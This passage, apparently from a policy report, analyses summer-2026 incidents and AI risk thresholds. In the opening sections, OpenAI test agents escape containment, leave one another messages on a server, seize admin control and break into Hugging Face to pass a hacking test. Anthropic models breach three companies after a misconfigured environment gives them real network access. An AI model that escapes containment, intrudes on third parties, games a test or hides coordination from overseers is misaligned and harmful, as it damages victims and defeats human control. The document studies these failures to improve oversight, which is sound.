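The incidents of summer 2026 tested several of these practices. In July, OpenAI's own agents (AI models that work through long tasks with tools) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with safeguards deliberately reduced. No customer was misusing a product, but OpenAI's staff still had to notice the problem, pass it to someone with authority, warn those affected and stop it, as they would with a criminal customer.

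OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a test that was meant to keep agents off the internet, apart from a server through which they could install software. In May the agents began leaving one another messages on that server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of this at around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

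The server failed late on 4 July. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test. In its review, METR counted about 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 on the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

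Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, reported it to law enforcement, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's tools raised a new alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

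Detection was slow, but escalation was the more serious failure. OpenAI had a correct alert two weeks before the break-in, and the people who investigated it understood much of what was happening. Yet by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know in early July about the message board or what it meant. A control diagram would show the feedback reaching the investigators but not the leaders who could act on it.

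The restart on 7 July was also a failure of change control. The repairs dealt with the server, but the same kinds of agent went back to the same kind of test. These agents had already shown that they would attack anything that kept them from getting a result. A reviewer who asked what would happen if the server had a second flaw might have delayed the restart.

OpenAI took longer than it should have to shut down the models involved. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July but did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. To switch models off quickly, a company needs an up-to-date list of where each one is running.

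In June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed the rule for the person on call. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who may order a pause, and it is building tools to halt tests across the company. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate with hindsight, and the alert of 27 June, which came much earlier, did not help.

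Independent evidence on these decisions is limited. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the decision of 27 June, the discovery of 5 July and the whole response from 19 July.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, from Mexico Business News, gives the sequence of events, and the table compares it with OpenAI's.

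| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First breach of another organisation's main systems | 11 July | April |
| Company links its models to a breach | 20 July | By 24 July |
| Tests stopped | 20 July | 23 July |
| Victims told | 20 July | 27 July |
| Public told | 21 July | 30 July |

A testing partner misconfigured an environment, so models that were supposed to practise on simulated networks could reach real ones. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected runs, which made up three incidents, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

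A random spot check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. To catch events this rare, a company has to screen every run automatically, or check directly whether a supposedly closed environment can reach the internet. The second check takes little effort and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

The earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The complaint seems fair, since Anthropic began to look two days after a competitor reported a similar failure. The episode is also good evidence for sharing incident reports, because the competitor's disclosure helped Anthropic find, within three days, a breach it had missed since April.

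Anthropic did better at stopping its tests, suspending all cybersecurity testing on the day it saw signs of possible internet access, before it had identified all three incidents. It took another three days to notify the organisations concerned. If a customer had been behind the intrusions, they might have had time to use what they had stolen before those organisations were notified.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its checks before release had not detected signs of such behaviour. It has added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that is deliberately misconfigured and has no permitted solution. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned new rules for outside testers, changes to containment and monitoring, and a review by METR.

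Nolan (2026) reported that both companies also paused some of their training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. So leading developers can stop expensive work when they decide to. But both companies paused only after outsiders had suffered a breach, and an indicator with a limit should trigger a pause sooner.

These cases provide less evidence about how well the companies would catch a criminal customer. Such a customer would face the monitoring that OpenAI left out of its tests, and OpenAI reports that the automatic review in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. But a criminal would try to hide and would have no reason to leave thousands of messages on the company's own server, so the victim's help would matter more. Hugging Face and OpenAI confirmed that they were investigating the same attack by comparing stolen passwords and the name of an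 account the agents had used. A hospital and an AI company could do the same if each knew whom to contact at the other.

### Duties to report and to audit

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when to inform the public and how much to disclose. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more detail, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Laws with fixed disclosure deadlines are meant to make such requests and subpoenas unnecessary.

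| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
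| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU duty applies to developers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk, and the American laws apply to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation.

Deadlines for reporting incidents generally run from when a company learns of the incident. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report later than one that watches closely. Under a 72-hour rule, the 72 hours for Anthropic's April breach would have begun only in late July. Regulators could reduce this advantage by also asking how long each incident went unnoticed.

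The laws also concentrate on severe events. California's definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would probably exclude a fraud against pensioners and the server compromise of 5 July, which was the most useful warning OpenAI received. Other companies will learn of near misses only if developers share them voluntarily, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum, one of the channels Campos and colleagues suggest.

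Duties to audit are weaker than duties to report. Listed companies in the United States must have an outside auditor for their accounts. For AI, the EU's code asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. These tests examine the model, so they wouldn't reveal that a route for contractors had no filter, or that an alert had gone no further than the person on call. To find such failures, an auditor would have to look at operating records. At the fictional company, she could pick a month in which the jailbreak count passed ten and check when the responsible manager learned of it and when the restriction took effect.

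## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The fictional company restricts its customers when it counts ten jailbreaks in a month, and it promises in its safety case that added harm will stay below $5 million a year. Someone had to choose both limits, and in older industries regulators usually set the most important ones.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear operators must show that each reactor's chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year, as Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The limit for a large release of radiation is stricter, at 1 in a million, because a damaged core inside an intact containment building may hurt nobody outside. France's limit for core damage is ten times as strict as the American one.

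These limits apply to each reactor separately. A country with 100 reactors exactly at the American limit for core damage would average one damaged core per century, and a country with 1,000 would average one every ten years. A limit for each AI model would likewise let the total risk rise if the number of models kept growing.

Aviation regulators set limits for each type of failure. Under American and European guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner is acceptable only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If airlines flew a type of aircraft for 50 million hours a year, a failure at that limit would occur about once in 20 years.

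Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers. It requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Touzet and colleagues explain that this means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose the fictional company has reduced its model's added harm to $3.7 million a year, below its limit of $5 million. Under a simple limit, it could stop there. Under ALARP, it would also have to consider a further safeguard that costs $1 million a year and prevents $600,000 of harm. If the regulator considers costs of up to three times the benefit proportionate (an invented figure), the company must pay for the safeguard. It could refuse a safeguard that cost $3 million a year and prevented the same amount of harm.

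For accidents that could kill many people, some regulators draw a curve that allows fewer accidents as the number of deaths rises. A Dutch guideline for chemical plants allows an accident with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths at most once in 10 million years. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore lowers the allowed frequency by a factor of 100.

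### Two risks with the same expected loss

The steepness of such a curve matters a lot for AI. Suppose that each year one release has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Both have an expected loss of $100 million a year.

Let the highest acceptable probability of losing *x* or more be

P(*x*) = 0.2 × ($1 billion ÷ *x*)ᵏ

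where a larger *k* makes the limit tighten faster as losses grow. The 0.2 is invented.

| *k* | Allowed chance of losing $1 billion or more | Allowed chance of losing $1 trillion or more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 | Both releases pass |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 million | The trillion-dollar risk is 500 times too high |

With *k* = 1, the allowed probability falls in inverse proportion to the loss, so the limit can't distinguish between the two releases. To distinguish them, the allowed probability has to fall faster than the loss rises, as it does in the Dutch guideline.

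The argument for a steep curve is that a country can recover from a $1 billion loss every ten years, while a single loss of $1 trillion could bankrupt insurers and overwhelm emergency services. The argument against it is that a death counts the same whether or not others die in the same accident. A regulator with a very steep curve might spend money on preventing one rare catastrophe when the same money would have saved more people from common accidents.

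Steep limits are also very hard to check. GovAI's median expert put the chance of a trillion-dollar computer worm at 0.095 per cent even without further progress in AI, which is nearly 5,000 times the limit for *k* = 2. If that estimate is anywhere near right, a regulator could apply this limit only to the risk that AI adds.

### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

Most industries use more than probabilities to decide how much risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that each combines pass-or-fail requirements with estimates of how likely other problems are.

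| Industry | Fixed requirement | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a major coolant leak even if the most important single safety system also fails | Estimates of core damage, releases and harm to the public |
| Aviation | The aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | A grid of likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Scores for the severity of known flaws, which mostly ignore how likely an attack is | Simulated losses in money |
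| Finance | Banks must survive a severe recession on paper | Estimates of the loss that a bank will exceed on only a few days |
| US Navy submarines | The hull must stay watertight and the boat must be able to recover from flooding | Mostly for new technology, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries |

The submarine programme is the strictest. It certifies a boat only on verifiable evidence, such as tests of materials, and does not accept probability estimates because nobody can verify them. Cybersecurity fits the pattern less well, since a severity score helps a company decide what to repair first but does not guarantee security.

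Nuclear engineers learned the limits of fixed requirements from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a sequence that their list of standard accidents had not prepared them for. Aviation regulators similarly added hazard searches and risk estimates from the late 1990s because aircraft that met every rule could still crash from a combination of human and technical problems.

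Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both approaches, and that some harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero". No industry in their comparison achieves this. An aircraft that can climb on one engine may still crash for another reason. A more realistic aim is to use fixed requirements to guarantee that a system survives particular events.

An engineer who certifies a reactor starts with a short list of credible accidents, but nobody can write a complete and stable list for a general-purpose AI model. Engineers can't test the model's parts separately, as they would test a pump. The model may also find a way around a rule that its developers thought was clear. Some of the worst outcomes are too dangerous to stage as tests. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI designs that engineers can prove are safe.

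Until then, fixed requirements seem more practical for the company operating the model. A regulator could require that no single employee can export the weights, that every route into the model has a filter, and that test environments have no connection to the internet. An inspector can check all three. Anthropic would have failed the filter requirement while its contractors' conversations went unfiltered.

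### From capability thresholds to risk thresholds

Most developers' limits are still capability thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in January 2026, compares the thresholds that developers had set for cyberattacks. A few contained numbers, but these measured different things, and none was a probability of harm. Magic used a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta referred to flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. In an early framework, OpenAI proposed a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks, but it later removed this threshold.

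The researchers also object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which developers can interpret as they like, and to limits that don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. They think developers concentrate too much on spectacular new abilities. In early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned networks, stole passwords and wrote ransom notes. A threshold based on AI's ability to discover unknown software flaws could miss a campaign like this.

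A risk threshold would cover such a campaign because it limits the harm regardless of how the attacker causes it. But a developer can more easily get the answer it wants from a risk estimate than from a test score, since estimates can differ as widely as they did in SaferAI's ransomware study. A sensible compromise is to set the limit in terms of harm and then work out the corresponding test score, as SaferAI did in its fictional Cybench example.

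The Berkeley researchers propose Bayesian networks for making that link. Their sample threshold is a change in attackers' methods that outpaces defenders or transforms the threat. They split it into areas such as finding flaws, stealing passwords and deceiving people, and use phishing to show how the method would work. The variables in that example include how convincing the messages are, who the attackers are, how many messages defenders detect, and how quickly defenders adapt.

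A much smaller network illustrates the calculation. Its two causes are whether cheap AI writes expert-level phishing messages and whether defenders adapt quickly. The table gives the probability that attackers outpace defenders for each combination of these. All the numbers are invented.

| AI's messages | Defenders adapt quickly | Defenders adapt slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level | 0.20 | 0.60 |
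| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Suppose analysts start with a 0.3 probability that the messages are expert-level and a 0.5 probability that defenders adapt quickly. The probability that attackers get ahead is then 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155.

Now a new model passes a test that 90 per cent of expert-level models pass, but only 20 per cent of ordinary ones. The probability that its messages are expert-level rises to

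(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

and the probability that attackers get ahead rises to 0.28. If defenders were certain to adapt quickly, it would fall to 0.14, slightly below where it started. The network therefore shows how much a test result matters and how much better defences would help.

Finding good numbers for a full network is much harder. The Berkeley researchers warn that security companies may exaggerate phishing because they sell protection against it. Reports can also differ in what they cover. In 2023, Google's Mandiant unit surveyed the whole field and found that attackers made only limited use of AI. In January 2025, Google described hackers using its Gemini models for many tasks, including phishing. This suggests that use had grown, but the difference in coverage makes it hard to say by how much.

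The researchers acknowledge that no data exist for checking whether a network has put an "intolerable" risk in the right place. They suggest several partial tests, such as checking whether the network would have predicted known attacks from earlier data. Their sample threshold also contains some of the vague language they criticise in others, including "rapid or dramatic shift". A network also can't determine whether a probability of 0.28 is too high, which they call "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

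### What the EU's code requires

European rules leave developers much of the decision about how much risk is acceptable. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may give these estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

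The developer must decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For each risk, it has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may add estimates of risk to these tiers. It can use other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and the code doesn't list it as one that always needs them. So a developer can sign the code, estimate a probability of harm, and still base its limit on capability alone.

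The code also requires a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that attackers might defeat. Suppose the fictional company decides that a model able to solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks is too dangerous to sell without stronger safeguards. If better tools could add 10 percentage points to the model's score and updates could add another 5, the company should require those safeguards at 45 per cent.

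If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. It may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer must also report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. For the fictional company, one such condition might be a jailbreak that spreads on social media.

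CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but can't loosen it at will just before a release. This helps protect against commercial pressure, but it does not protect the public from a developer that set a high limit at the start.

### Marginal risk

A developer can also make its limit easier to meet by counting only marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already available. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks, for example, is based on the help a model gives beyond what other public research and tools provide.

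The case for this approach is that blocking a model prevents no harm if attackers can do exactly the same with another one, and it deprives honest customers of a useful service.

The main objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose expected harm starts at $100 million a year, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10 per cent to the current level. After ten releases that each add the full 10 per cent, expected harm is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as high, or $259 million a year, even though no single decision looks reckless. The permitted increase also grows, from $10 million for the first release to about $24 million for the tenth. The Berkeley researchers warn that comparing each new model with earlier AI can lead to "a gradual normalization of intolerable risks".

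One remedy is to keep the original baseline. If the regulator also capped expected harm at 50 per cent above its starting level, it would refuse the fifth release. The cap is meant to protect the public, and the total harm matters most to them, though the fifth model's developer could fairly complain that its model adds no larger a percentage than the first one did.

Arguments from marginal risk are more persuasive when no one can withdraw the alternatives. A regulator can't recall an open-weight model, so it is reasonable to treat that model as part of the baseline. Competitors' hosted models are different because a regulator could require all of them to add the same safeguard at once. If each developer could instead justify leaving out the safeguard by pointing to the others, none of them would have to add it.

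The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* applies marginal reasoning fairly narrowly. It exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model can be downloaded, since thieves would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

### How competition entered Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has changed its position on whether a developer's limits should depend on what its competitors do. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce its models' risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. The company gave up that approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

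The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could help create weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to succeed. This would probably require security at about RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to harm, and advise governments on them. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

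Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Whether this argument is right depends on what happens when a developer pauses. Suppose three developers each have 100 customers who are planning attacks. Five per cent succeed with the safest developer's model and 10 per cent with each of the others, for a total of 25 successful attacks. If the safest developer pauses and all its attackers switch, the total rises to 30. If more than half of them give up instead, the pause reduces the total. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the chance that a pause persuades competitors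 or governments to act.

The old policy also created a perverse incentive, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Reaching a higher threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. The new policy instead requires regular reports on the overall risk, including whether the benefits of the company's models justify it. Removing those consequences may make Anthropic more candid, but they were also much of what made the threshold a limit.

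Anthropic kept some conditional promises, including one to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it paused some training after its models broke into three organisations. But outsiders can hold a company to a promise more easily than they can get it to use its freedom to pause. Even a promise may not last long, since the policy was in its ninth version by July.

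### Who should choose

Developers are well placed to propose risk limits. They have the best information, since they see test results before anyone else, and they can change a limit within days when a new attack appears. But they also profit from a release while other people bear most of the harm, so they should not be the ones to decide which limits to adopt.

Regulators can apply one limit to every competitor, which would address Anthropic's main worry. In the four sectors that Behrens and Özcan studied (nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation), governments commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet the limit. *Affirmative safety* recommends the same division of work for AI. As an illustration, it suggests a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. A regulator would also need to specify whether the probability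 applies to a year, a model or a developer, and define what counts as a major security risk.

Insurers have their own money at stake, so they have a strong reason to estimate risk honestly and charge careless developers more. This incentive works best for frequent, moderate losses. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year for a 1-in-10 annual chance of a $1 billion loss, but only $100,000 a year for a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion loss. It has little reason to worry about the remaining $999 billion, so its prices would encourage developers to focus on preventing the smaller loss instead of the larger one.

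The public has the strongest claim to decide, because its members would suffer the harm and most of them never agreed to the risk. The pensioners in the letter fraud, for example, had no contract with the AI company. Most people have no considered view on a 1-in-5-million chance, but they can say whether they would accept more fraud in return for cheaper services, or how much worse they consider one huge disaster than many small ones. A legislature could settle questions like these, and a regulator could turn the answers into limits that developers can test their systems against.

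Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable. They say these groups have used talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify looser limits, especially for military AI. They want the large general-purpose models that armed forces adopt to meet the demanding standards that societies developed for nuclear and defence systems during the Cold War. They argue that weaker standards would harm national security, which supporters cite to justify them.

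Waiting can also be dangerous if a rival country fields a working system first, but this supports faster adoption only if the system works well enough to be an advantage. A country may be worse off for adopting a system early if an enemy can mislead the system or extract secrets from it. The usual way to find out beforehand is to assess the system against established standards.
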